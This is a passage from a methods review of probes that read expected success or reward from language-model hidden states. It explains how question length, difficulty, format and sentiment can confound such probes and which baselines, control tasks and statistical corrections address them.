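A mixture of value and sentiment is probably the most common result, given how much the directions for valence, truth and morality overlap in the models researchers have examined. A probe that is slightly affected by tone can still be useful if it ranks wins described in a gloomy tone above losses described in a cheerful one. However, a change in its output on ordinary text could come from either value or tone. Projecting out a sentiment direction might reduce the problem, but it could also remove part of the value signal.

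If the probe's output tracks none of the candidate variables, the researcher should first try the probe on plain announcements such as "You win 5 points" and "You lose 5 points". If it fails on these too, it has not transferred from its training data. If it succeeds on these but fails on the contracts, it probably relied on the words "win" and "lose".

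## Checking whether a reward probe reads length, difficulty or format

Question length alone predicts a language model's successes better than chance, because long questions tend to be harder and models get hard questions wrong more often. A probe of expected success can therefore do well by measuring length, even on texts that have no tone and make no claim to agree with.

Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of short and long questions, and a model gets 80 per cent of the short ones right but only 40 per cent of the long ones. A probe that detects only whether a question is long would have an AUROC of 0.71 for predicting whether the model answers correctly. Its AUROC would be 0.5 within either length group.

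This problem is rarely as severe in animal experiments, because the researcher decides which picture predicts more juice and can make all the pictures the same size. With benchmark questions, the researcher doesn't decide which ones the model answers correctly, and their length, difficulty and answer format are all related to whether it does.

### How length, difficulty and format predict correctness

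A long question often contains more conditions to keep track of, and a long answer may mean that the problem is hard for the model. A limit on answer length can also link length to correctness by itself. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, found an example in GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. With a limit of 224 tokens, 60.6 per cent of a model's answers were marked correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2 per cent of the answers that the grading program could read were correct. Many of the answers marked wrong under the shorter limit had run out of tokens, so a probe could have predicted the labels by predicting which answers would be long.

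Format affects both the chance of success and the grading. A model can guess a yes-or-no answer correctly half the time but will rarely guess a formula. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, found that their labels marked some correct answers as wrong because the model had written "true" where the reference answer was "yes". Of their smaller model's incorrect solutions, 47 per cent were to questions whose reference answer was yes, no or a letter. In such data, a probe can partly predict the label by recognising the type of question, whatever the model expects.

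Difficulty is a harder case because it isn't separate from expected success. A question is difficult for a particular model if that model is unlikely to answer it correctly, so a probe that reads this is measuring what it should. But a probe could reach the same AUROC by reading signs of difficulty visible in the text, or how hard the question is for models in general.

The cleanest way to hold difficulty constant is to compare a right and a wrong attempt at the same question. The monkeys' repeated bids for the same amount of juice allowed a similar comparison. For a language model, this comparison requires reading the hidden state after the answer has begun, because until then both attempts have the same text and therefore the same hidden state.

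### The "value neuron" probe

Xu and colleagues use a probe to read a model's expected success before it writes anything. The probe has two layers, with 1,024 units in the first. They trained it by temporal-difference learning, which adjusts each estimate towards the next to minimise the sum of the squared prediction errors. The only reward comes after the last token, and is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the probe's estimates are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 and the answer is correct, the errors are about 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, and their squares add up to 0.09.

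The researchers chose temporal-difference learning because a probe trained directly on the final reward might rely on fixed properties of the question. Temporal-difference learning doesn't remove that risk. The estimate before the answer begins still has to match the rewards that usually follow, so if long questions usually end in failure, lower estimates for them reduce the error. The discount factor, 0.99999 per token, also makes the target depend slightly on answer length. At the start, a correct answer has a target value of 0.99 if it takes 1,000 tokens, but 0.85 if it takes 16,000, the maximum allowed.

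They then pruned the probe. For each entry of the hidden state, they summed the absolute weights connecting it to the probe's first layer, then removed the entries with the smallest sums. The AUROC barely fell even when less than 1 per cent of the entries remained. In a model with 4,096 entries per hidden state, that leaves about 40 value neurons.

Pruning shows that the probe can work with only a few entries, but it doesn't show what they encode. The researchers point out that a few entries can suffice in principle because the chance of success is a single number. Question length is also a single number, so a length probe might work just as well after pruning.

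### Value neurons against question length

Xu and colleagues tested how well the probe predicts success by comparing it with four other methods on MATH500 and on ARC, a set of school science questions. The table shows the AUROC for the value neurons, a linear probe on the whole hidden state, and question length.

| Model and benchmark | Value neurons | Linear probe | Question length | Value neurons minus length |
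|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.63 | +0.06 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.62 | +0.11 |
| Gemma-3-4B, MATH500 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.71 | +0.01 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, MATH500 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.77 | −0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.55 | +0.11 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, ARC | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.54 | +0.09 |
| Gemma-3-4B, ARC | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.49 | +0.10 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, ARC | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.65 | −0.02 |
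| Average | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.62 | +0.05 |

Question length did better than the linear probe on average. For Qwen3.5-0.8B, it also did better than the value neurons on both benchmarks. On average, though, the value neurons outperformed length by 0.03 on MATH500 and 0.07 on ARC.

The comparison also favoured the value neurons, because the researchers used the best pruning ratio in each case, while question length had no setting to tune. They list 15 ratios, and the best of 15 noisy results usually overstates performance somewhat. The results are noisy because the 80 per cent training split leaves about 100 MATH500 questions for evaluation. If a model gets 70 of them right, an AUROC of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.05, as large as the value neurons' average lead.

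The models' stated confidence was at a similar disadvantage because, unlike the probe, it could not use labelled examples to learn which direction meant success. For Phi on ARC it scored 0.29, so the model usually stated more confidence on questions it went on to get wrong. Reversing the scale would give 0.71, above the value neurons' 0.63.

If the probe's lead over question length is real, the probe can't be measuring length alone, but it could still be using other features of the text, such as the topic or the number of symbols. It is also unclear how much the probe and length overlap, because no test combined them. Combining length (0.62) with the probe (0.67) would give about 0.70 if their scores are normally distributed and the two signals are unrelated. The result would stay at 0.67 if the probe already contained all the predictive information in length. For Qwen3.5-0.8B, the value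 neurons do worse than length, but a combined test might show that they add information to it.

Xu and colleagues also report results that favour their interpretation. A probe they trained on MATH500 with Llama scored 0.692 on GSM8K without retraining, compared with 0.661 for question length and 0.641 for the linear probe. A probe that had only learned the topics of competition problems should have done worse. But the relation between length and success holds on both benchmarks, so a length signal would transfer too.

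The selected entries were also fairly stable. When the researchers kept 1 per cent of the entries, the sets from Qwen-2.5-7B and a version trained further by reinforcement learning shared about 44 per cent of their entries, far more than chance would produce. However, a probe for length might also select the same entries repeatedly. Zeroing the value neurons impaired reasoning much more than zeroing random entries, but this result is more about what the entries do than what the probe reads from them.

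On a different set of mathematics problems, the probe's AUROC at the end of the answer was mostly above 0.8 in four models. At that position the probe has access to the whole solution, including its length, and the researchers report no answer-length baseline there.

### Stronger text baselines on long solutions

Subhnil and colleagues compared hidden states with a richer description of the text. They sampled 144,000 solutions from each of two Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 35,854 hard mathematics problems. Their probe, a small transformer, read hidden states from two layers at each step of a solution and predicted whether the final answer was correct. The text baseline used eleven features, including how often the model checked its work or backtracked, where the final answer appeared, and how many sentences the solution contained.

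| Predictor of a correct answer | AUROC, 4B model | AUROC, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model on the text features | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Boosted decision trees on the same features | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Probe after removing length, difficulty and format | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Before evaluating the probes, the researchers decided that a lead below 0.05 would not count as evidence that a probe used information in the hidden states. The lead over the boosted trees was just under 0.04 for both models, which was clearly above zero but too small to pass. The probe would have passed easily against the linear model on the same eleven features. A weak baseline can therefore make a probe look much better than it is, especially when the probe is nonlinear.

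Adding the probe's output to the text features raised the AUROC by between 0.034 and 0.041, so the probe's output contains information that those features lack. The combination scored barely higher than the probe alone, which suggests that the probe's output already contains most of the predictive information in the text features.

For the last row of the table, the researchers regressed the probe's output on solution length, problem difficulty, problem source, answer length and whether the answer was a number, then scored the residual. This removed a little over a quarter of the probe's advantage over chance. The residual may still depend on length, because a linear regression doesn't remove nonlinear relationships.

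In a different comparison, Subhnil and colleagues tested whether the probe tracks expected success or only the correctness of the final answer. They ran rollouts from many points in each incorrect solution. Some solutions remained recoverable to the end, meaning that more than 10 per cent of continuations from the last tested point still succeeded. Others became unrecoverable partway through. A probe of expected success should score the recoverable solutions higher at the final step, but this probe scored the unrecoverable solution higher in 67 per cent of pairs for the 4B model and 76 per cent for the 8B model.

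Length and difficulty don't fully explain this. With controls for length, difficulty, answer position and the initial chance of success, the 8B probe still misclassified unrecoverable solutions as correct 12.5 percentage points more often than recoverable ones. For the 4B model, the difference was only 3.7 points. A second probe, trained on success rates from rollouts, ranked the two kinds of solution in the expected order. The probes also differed in several other ways, so the labels may not be the only cause. But a probe that predicts final answers with a score of 0.81 can evidently be wrong about whether a solution is still worth continuing.

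The researchers also tried to locate the step where a solution became unrecoverable. This failing step usually came about 70 to 75 per cent of the way through, so their baseline used only the number of steps and always guessed the same fraction, which they fitted on other problems. With a fraction of 0.75, it would guess step 15 of a solution whose steps run from 0 to 20. For the 4B model, the baseline came within two steps of the correct step 46.9 per cent of the time, compared with 46.3 per cent for a probe trained on the failing steps. The probe did not beat the baseline in any of ten runs. For the 8B model, the only probe they tested reached 40.5 or 42.9 per cent, depending on its inputs, compared with 50.3 per cent for the baseline.

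The average of five of the 4B probes, however, beat the length rule by 2.6 points under one way of weighting the training loss, though not clearly under the other. The probes may therefore contain some information about the failing step that is too noisy to be useful without averaging. The labels were also noisy, because each point's label came from only 4 to 16 rollouts, and an extraction error caused many hidden states to be read from slightly too early in the text.

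One probe did pass the researchers' test. It separated problems that the model had no real chance of solving from problems where it had a chance and lost it. The probe scored 0.72 on the 8B model, compared with 0.67 for the best baseline, a lead of 0.055, and its lead on the 4B model was 0.049. Its input was a sparse recoding of the model's activity with 983,040 entries. The same method did worse than the text baseline when applied to the ordinary hidden states.

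### Two answers to the same question

Kirin's study compared attempts at the same question. It used a linear probe to read the hidden states of Ouro-RLTT, a looped model that runs its 48 layers four times on every token. The main task was a set of logic puzzles in which the model gets a few facts and rules and must decide whether a statement is true, false or unknown.

An earlier version of the study used the model's reasoning up to the line with the final answer. By then, 56 per cent of the answers in one set had already stated the correct conclusion, so the probe could have been checking a written answer instead of forecasting one. Kirin therefore used only the first 48 tokens and excluded answers that had already reached a conclusion.

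On the first set of puzzles, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.758. The number of proof steps and the length of the prompt together reached 0.686 without any hidden states. The probabilities the model gave its own tokens reached only 0.515, but they are a weak baseline because they contain little information about difficulty.

| Puzzles | What the baseline contains | Gain from adding hidden states | 95% interval |
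|---|---|---|---|
| First set | Token probabilities | 0.243 | 0.129 to 0.365 |
| First set | Token probabilities, proof depth and prompt length | 0.073 | −0.014 to 0.162 |
| Second set | Token probabilities | 0.153 | 0.047 to 0.259 |
| Second set | Token probabilities and six question features | 0.053 | −0.006 to 0.109 |

The second set had 1,164 new puzzles, all with deep proofs, and Kirin finalized the analysis plan before generating the data. The gain of about 0.05 is uncertain partly because only 59 of the held-out answers were wrong. The gain also depended slightly on how the software split the questions for cross-validation, and the interval excluded zero in 16 of 31 alternative splits.

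However, difficulty can't fully explain the probe's performance. For pairs of answers to the same question, the probe scored the correct answer higher 74 per cent of the time. The baseline did so 52 per cent of the time, because most of its features are identical for both answers.

However, in 78 per cent of a larger set of pairs, the wrong answer reached a conclusion earlier than the right one. The probe chose correctly in 76 per cent of those pairs but in only 52 per cent of the others. It may be detecting that the model is about to answer too quickly, which is useful for predicting errors but isn't a general estimate of success. A classifier given only the words in the same 48 tokens picked the right answer 75 per cent of the time, so the sign of haste seems to be visible in the text.

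The within-question result did not clearly replicate elsewhere. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 53 per cent of pairs on 2,000 GSM8K problems, and in 57 per cent on the logic puzzles in a related model. Chance could explain both figures. In an earlier GSM8K test, the text sometimes ended where the correct number first appeared, so its length depended on the label. The results of that test seemed more favourable, with hidden states raising the AUROC from 0.731 to 0.797, but three length features alone reached 0.687.

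### Baselines that see only the prompt

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) compared probes with four prompt-only baselines and reported their lead over the best one. The first baseline used word frequencies, and the second used numerical features of the question. The third added the question's subject area to those features, and the fourth also added how well known the answer was. The 784 questions covered famous facts, obscure facts, and events after the models' training data ended. The probes read the last token of the prompt.

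The obscure facts were important because a probe can predict errors from the year in the question if a test contains only famous facts and recent events. Text features alone identified the recent events with about 95 per cent accuracy.

For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe predicted correct answers better than the baseline by 2.4 percentage points across all questions and by 3.0 points on questions about earlier events, but it did 2.5 points worse on obscure facts. None of these differences clearly exceeded the variation between test folds. Kazei also reported the best of 29 layers, which favored the probe.

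The Llama 3.2 3B probe beat the best prompt baseline by 24.9 points on PopQA and about 21 points on TriviaQA, both public trivia benchmarks. The Qwen3-1.7B probe led by only 4.4 points on PopQA. Model size doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the larger Qwen3-4B had a lead of only 5.8 points on PopQA. Llama's probe also transferred between data sets, keeping 81 per cent of its lead over always guessing the more common label. This is the strongest evidence so far that a hidden state contains information about success beyond what a simple reading of the question provides. Kazei suggests that Llama's later training may be responsible, since its developers taught it to refuse questions that it tended to answer confidently and wrongly.

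Kazei also trained probes to distinguish upcoming refusals from confabulations, which are confident wrong answers. The probes beat the prompt baselines by 7.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B, but only 2.2 for Llama on the same questions. For Qwen, the probe was fairly clearly reading the first word of the coming reply. The ten tokens that its direction favoured most were all forms of "as", and Qwen's refusals nearly always began with "As of my knowledge cutoff". A probe that beats a text-only baseline is decoding something from inside the model, but it may be decoding the coming action rather than value.

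Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, built linear probes for difficulty. They ran a reference model on 497 olympiad problems, recorded how many tokens it generated for each, and trained the probes to predict the logarithm of that number from the hidden states for the problem alone. They then used the predicted difficulty to guess whether a model that had correctly solved other problems would still succeed after someone reworded them or added a contradictory condition.

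The probe was right in 28 of 34 labelled cases. Predicting from question length alone was right in 24, and always giving the same answer for each model was right in 18. On two hidden test sets, the probe got 10 of 14 and 14 of 21 cases right, one more than the best baseline each time. The baselines there included familiarity, measured as the average surprisal of the problem's tokens under the model. These samples are very small, and the researchers had already looked at the 34 labelled cases when they decided to count easy problems as robust.

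On another set of mathematics problems, the AUROC for predicting robustness from easiness fell from 0.88 to 0.35, so harder problems now seemed more robust. The researchers attribute most of this reversal to one kind of rewording that often broke answers and that the test's designers had applied more often to easy problems. Surface features also explained about half of the variation in the probe's output. Even an accurate difficulty probe is an unreliable substitute for a probe of the outcome itself, because the relation between difficulty and outcome depends on the test's design.

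### Which probes beat the text

The leads below come from different tasks and measures, so they aren't directly comparable in size.

| Study and target | Baseline | Probe's lead | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues: success, before the answer | Question length | 0.05 AUROC on average | Best pruning ratio; behind for one of four models |
| Subhnil and colleagues: correctness of a solution | Eleven text features | Just under 0.04 AUROC | Below the researchers' own threshold |
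| Subhnil and colleagues: failing step | Number of steps | None for any single probe | Noisy labels |
| Kirin: success, after 48 tokens | Question features and token probabilities | About 0.05 AUROC when added | Interval just includes zero |
| Kazei: correct answers, Qwen3-1.7B | Best of four prompt baselines | 2 to 4 points on two of the data sets | Within noise on the study's own questions |
| Kazei: correct answers, Llama 3.2 3B | Best of four prompt baselines | 21 to 25 points | Trivia questions |
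| Ishraq and colleagues: robust answers | Question length | 4 more of 34 cases | Relation reverses on other problems |

Apart from Llama's probe, the probes have only modest leads over their baselines. Where studies found large leads over weak baselines, such as token probabilities, most of the lead disappeared when the researchers added simple facts about the question. Llama's result is therefore worth repeating with a stronger baseline, for example a language model fine-tuned to predict Llama's errors from the question text. On the logic puzzles, a fine-tuned text reader did about as well as Kirin's probe in most comparisons, while simple word counts did worse across questions.

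### Length bias in reward models

Length bias is a long-standing problem in reward models. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) attributes it to preference data in which the chosen replies are disproportionately long, so the models could learn that longer replies are better. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes similar biases towards formatting, including bold text, exclamation marks and many paragraphs.

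The direction of length bias now varies. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on GSM8K problems. Each problem had a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct answer of about the same length (171 words) and a wordier version of the correct answer (477 words). An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct answer over the wrong one equally often, whether the correct answer is the short version or the wordy one.

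An older model usually preferred the correct answer when it was wordy, but did no better than chance when the two answers had similar lengths. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. Fein and colleagues reduced the gap by projecting one direction out of the hidden state, without losing accuracy on the shorter answers.

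A probe trained on reward-model scores inherits whichever bias the reward model has. A researcher who assumes that length always raises the score could apply the wrong correction. It is safer to measure the reward model's scores on matched answers first, then check whether the probe shows the same gap.

### Crossing length with success

The most direct test for a probe of expected success compares long, easy questions with short, hard ones. The researcher uses rollouts to measure the model's success on each of a set of short and long questions, then keeps the long ones the model usually gets right and the short ones it usually gets wrong. Without noise, a probe that reads expected success should rank every long, easy question above every short, hard one, for an AUROC of 1. A probe that simply gives longer questions lower scores would have an AUROC of 0.

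Benchmarks may not contain enough long, easy questions, but researchers can create them by padding short ones. For example, they can put a paragraph about a shop where someone is adding up the bill before "What is 17 + 26?" Ishraq and colleagues note that irrelevant details can make models fail, so researchers have to measure the success rate again with new rollouts on the padded questions.

Format needs a slightly different approach because it can itself change the chance of success. Suppose a model solves an open question 20 per cent of the time. If the question has four possible answers and the model guesses whenever it can't solve it, the model succeeds 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 40 per cent of the time. A good probe should therefore output a higher value for the multiple-choice version. To detect a format bias, the researcher should compare the multiple-choice question with a different open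 question that the model also gets right 40 per cent of the time. The probe's output should be the same for both, just as a value cell responds equally to two juices that a monkey likes equally.

Testing whether a probe reads general difficulty requires a second model. The researcher can choose some questions that the first model solves 80 per cent of the time and the second only 20 per cent, and others where the rates are reversed. A probe of the first model's expected success should score the first group higher. General difficulty is about the same in both groups, so a probe that reads only difficulty would not distinguish them. The two models may be good at different topics, so the researcher still has to compare the probe with a text baseline trained on the first model's results.

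None of these tests can show whether a probe tracks the progress of a particular attempt. That requires comparing right and wrong answers to the same question, read at the same number of tokens and matched on how soon they reach a conclusion. Kirin had only 52 pairs in which the wrong answer did not reach a conclusion first. The probe's 52 per cent success rate on those pairs is too imprecise to show whether any signal remains when the wrong answer has no head start.

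## Analysing the data so that confounds cannot pass as value

More pairs of answers would have made Kirin's last comparison more precise, but a large sample can't rescue an analysis that lets a confound through. The analysis of a reward probe should proceed in this order:

1. Split the data by question, so that no question appears in both the training set and the test set.
2. Fit the text-only baseline.
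3. Fit the probe on the same training questions.
4. Test what the probe adds to the baseline.
5. Compare right and wrong answers to the same question.
6. Test the probe on data that reverse the confound.

### Splitting by question and fitting the baseline

Suppose a model answers half of the questions correctly 90 per cent of the time and the other half 10 per cent of the time, and the researcher samples ten answers to each. If the split assigns answers at random, nearly every test question also has answers in the training set. A probe could then reach an AUROC of 0.90 by recognising each question and memorising its success rate, but it would score 0.5 on new questions. All answers to a question therefore belong on the same side of the split, as do reworded versions of the question and problems from the same template with different numbers.

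The researcher should build the baseline before the probe, to avoid the temptation to stop improving it once the probe is ahead. The baseline should be trained on the same questions as the probe, with a comparably flexible model and as many settings to tune, since published probes lost most of their lead when the text-only baseline was strong. The researcher should also decide in advance how large a lead the probe needs.

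### Control tasks and probe capacity

A flexible probe can succeed by memorising its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes on the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising which one goes with which word. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

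| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Two layers, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two layers, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger two-layer probe beats the linear one by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 points on the meaningless one, so its small advantage on the real task could come from memorisation. Shrinking the hidden layer, penalising large weights or using fewer training examples could make probes more selective, but dropout, which randomly switches off inputs during training, did not consistently help. Xu and colleagues' reward probe has 1,024 units, which may suit a harder task than labelling nouns and verbs, but a control task would be an easy way to check.

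Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Hewitt and Liang found that the linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may be more accurate on the first layer because the word is easier to identify there.

To measure how much a reward probe memorises, the researcher has to assign random labels by something that appears in both the training and test sets, such as the topic, the source of the problem or the position in the response. If each question gets its own random label and the data is split by question, no probe can do better than chance, so a higher score means that the split has leaked.

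*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for position. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's chain of reasoning into another run will succeed, which happens more often for states from early in the chain. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. A second shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves the success rate there but breaks any other link between label and hidden state. All 50 probes at the layers the paper focuses on beat this second control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in a Llama model and 0.26 in a Qwen model, so position alone can't explain the probes' performance.

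Other researchers dispute how much a control task reveals. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the task hardly resembles language, because each word has only one label and the best solution is to memorise them. In real sentences, a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48 per cent on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but another test in the same study suggested the opposite. The researchers questioned the assumption that hidden states can't already contain what a random task requires. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces selectivity with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the hidden states. A probe that memorises needs a longer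 description, so researchers don't have to tune the probe's size by hand.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* takes high selectivity as a sign that the hidden state encodes the target property. This inference is too strong for reward probes, because a probe that reads sentiment instead of reward would also be highly selective. Such a probe has learned a general rule and does not need to memorise.

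### Four ways to treat a known confound

A researcher who already suspects a confound can balance it in the design, match on it afterwards, regress it out of the hidden states or include it as a predictor. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, compared such methods on brain scans of 122 women and 95 men. They trained a classifier to tell the men from the women and wanted to know how well it did without relying on brain size. Men have larger brains on average, and brain size alone gave a score of about 0.8, where chance was 0.5.

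**Including the confound as a predictor** works in an ordinary regression because the researcher looks at the coefficients, each of which is adjusted for the other predictors. A decoding study reports one score for the whole model, and adding a predictor that correlates with the label tends to raise that score. *Confounds in neuroimaging* calls this counterproductive because the confound carries the information that the decoder isn't supposed to use. The method is useful if the researcher first scores the confound alone and counts only how much the full model improves on that score, as in step 4.

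**Balancing** means designing the data so that the confound and the label are unrelated. Snoek and colleagues warn that a correlation of zero doesn't guarantee this. Suppose every correct answer has 200 words, half of the wrong answers have 100 and the other half have 300. Length and correctness are uncorrelated, but a two-layer probe could use length to separate correct answers from wrong ones perfectly.

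**Matching** means discarding data until the correlation disappears. For the grey-matter scans, this removed 46 per cent of the participants. Accuracy often rose after matching, although it should have fallen with fewer participants and no confound to exploit. The discarded participants tended to be the ones who were hard to classify. In the most extreme of 1,000 simulated data sets, matching raised accuracy from 0.59 to 0.80, and the classifier mislabelled 75 per cent of the discarded cases but 20 per cent of the retained ones. A researcher who matches right and wrong answers on length should therefore score the probe on the discarded answers too.

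Snoek and colleagues extend this criticism to balancing before the data are collected. It applies when researchers balance by selecting cases, such as men with small brains, but not when they set the confound themselves, because writing every outcome in both a cheerful and a gloomy tone discards nothing. A set of long, easy questions and short, hard ones is an intermediate case. It can show that a probe relies on length, but the probe's score on it doesn't estimate how well it works on an ordinary benchmark.

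**Regressing out** the confound means predicting each number in the hidden state from the confound c and keeping the remainder:

h_corrected = h − βc

When Snoek and colleagues estimated β from all participants at once, the scores fell below chance in many analyses. The simplest case is a confound that predicts the label perfectly. The regression then gives each feature the same average in both classes across the whole data set. If a feature still happens to average 0.1 more in the positive cases than in the negative ones in the training four fifths, it must average 0.4 less in the positive cases in the remaining fifth. A classifier that learns the training difference therefore tends to misclassify the test cases. In simulated data with no signal, 1,000 features and a perfect confound, accuracy fell to 0 per cent.

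The remedy is to estimate β on the training data alone and apply it to both the training and test data. The scores were then lower than with no control but still above chance, as expected if the scans contained some information besides brain size. *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice* also found that this version gave a better estimate of performance on new data. *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control* takes the same precaution and then tests its decoders on a separate group of people.

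The faulty version may already have misled neuroscientists. Snoek and colleagues note that Todd and colleagues (2013) could no longer decode which rule people were following after regressing reaction time out of the whole data set. A later study controlled for reaction time differently and still found widespread decoding. A null result after confound regression can therefore be an artefact of the method.

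Even when done correctly, regressing out a confound leaves its nonlinear effects in place and removes any value information it shares. If reward and sentiment correlate at 0.60, regressing out sentiment removes 36 per cent of the variance in a direction that encodes only reward, so a lower score afterwards doesn't show that the lost part was sentiment.

### How a noisy control leaves the confound in place

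All the adjustments so far assume that the researcher has measured the confound well. Suppose a probe's score correlates with reward at 0.60 and with measured sentiment at 0.50, and measured sentiment correlates with reward at 0.60. Write P for the probe's score, R for reward and S for sentiment. The partial correlation, which estimates how strongly P and R would correlate among texts with the same sentiment, is

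r(PR·S) = (r_PR − r_PS × r_SR) / √((1 − r_PS²)(1 − r_SR²))

= (0.60 − 0.50 × 0.60) / √(0.75 × 0.64) = 0.30 / 0.69 = 0.43

Regression leads to the same conclusion. Sentiment alone explains 36 per cent of the variance in reward, and adding the probe raises this to 48 per cent. The probe seems to detect something about reward that sentiment doesn't explain.

But a sentiment classifier makes mistakes. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variance that reflects the true quantity, and random error in the measure weakens its correlations with everything else. If the reliability is q, dividing an observed correlation by √q estimates the correlation with true sentiment. Putting the corrected values into the formula gives

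r_corrected = (r_PR − r_PS × r_SR / q) / √((1 − r_PS² / q)(1 − r_SR² / q))

With a reliability of 0.7, the product in the numerator rises from 0.30 to 0.43, and the partial correlation falls to 0.17 / 0.56 = 0.31. With a reliability of 0.5, the product is 0.60, which equals the correlation between probe and reward, so the partial correlation is zero.

| Reliability of the sentiment measure | Corrected partial correlation |
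|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 0.41 |
| 0.8 | 0.37 |
| 0.7 | 0.31 |
| 0.6 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 |
| 0.45 | −0.22 |

The same observed 0.43 is therefore compatible with a substantial link to reward, no link or a negative one. Lord (1972), in *Significance Test for a Partial Correlation Corrected for Attenuation*, warned that even the sign of the true partial correlation can't be safely inferred from noisy scores, and that the corrected figure can have an overwhelming sampling error. The bottom of the table shows why, since changing the reliability from 0.5 to 0.45 moves the result by 0.22.

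Sorjonen, Melin and Ingre (2020), in *Accounting for Expected Adjusted Effect*, give a formula for how reliable the control must be for the finding to hold. For the estimate in this example, the required reliability is 0.5. They recommend using the lower end of the confidence interval instead, which raises the requirement to about 0.59 with 200 texts. A researcher who can't show that the sentiment measure is at least that reliable shouldn't claim an independent effect.

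Estimating reliability takes care with language models. Running the same classifier twice gives the same answer, errors included, so agreement between the runs is not evidence of reliability. Two classifiers trained on similar data may make the same errors, so their agreement can overstate their reliability. Independent human ratings of a sample of the texts are a better check.

Controlling for a noisy measure of a confound removes only part of its effect, and the remainder is more likely to reach significance in a larger sample. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated 120 days on which hot weather raised both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of the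 heat, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33. The ratings left a significant false effect in 92 per cent of 10,000 repetitions. With weaker correlations of 0.2, a reliability of 0.8 and 30,000 cases, the false-positive rate was 25 per cent instead of 5. Probe studies often have samples of that size.

Westfall and Yarkoni also found that moderately reliable measures could produce more false positives than very unreliable ones. Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, traced this to the assumption that the predictor and the confound are equally unreliable. If only the confound's reliability varies, a better measure of it always leaves a smaller false correlation. So a mediocre sentiment score is still worth including as a control, but it can't support the claim that sentiment no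 longer matters.

Crossing tone with payoff avoids the difficulty because it makes sentiment and reward uncorrelated by construction. The product in the numerator is then zero regardless of reliability, so no correction is needed. A crossed design therefore provides stronger evidence than any statistical adjustment.

### Slow drifts that look like value

Two unrelated quantities that both change slowly will often seem to correlate. Lotem Elber-Dorozko and Yonatan Loewenstein showed how this affects neuroscience in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (2018). They simulated a learner that chose between two actions over an average of 174 trials. The chances of reward stayed the same for a block of trials and then changed, so the learner's estimate of each action's value rose and fell gradually. Neuroscientists usually identify an action-value neuron by regressing its firing on these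 estimates and checking that the firing follows exactly one of them.

The researchers then simulated neurons whose firing drifted at random, independently of the task. The standard analysis identified 42 per cent of them as action-value neurons, when chance should have produced slightly under 10 per cent. It also identified 42 per cent of simulated neurons that did encode an action value, so the result for a single neuron gave almost no evidence of whether it encoded one.

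The same thing happened with real recordings. When the researchers compared them with simulated values from an experiment the animals had never taken part in, the analysis classified 36 per cent of neurons in a monkey's motor cortex as "action-value neurons", along with 23 per cent in the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats and 43 per cent in the basal ganglia of rats. Doubling the number of blocks didn't help, because the test treats every trial as independent. More trials make the correlations look more significant without making the drifts any less alike.

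Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein proposed comparing each neuron's activity with the values from its own session and with those from other sessions. A real action-value neuron should match its own session best. In the rat basal ganglia, this test reduced the share of neurons classified as action-value neurons from 32 to 3.6 per cent. However, the test is less sensitive and detected only 29 per cent of the simulated neurons that did encode values. They also suggested mixing the reward conditions at random from trial to trial. With that design, a regression of late firing on the true reward probabilities detected 59 per cent of the real action-value neurons and misclassified only 8.5 per cent of the drifting neurons, the rate expected by chance.

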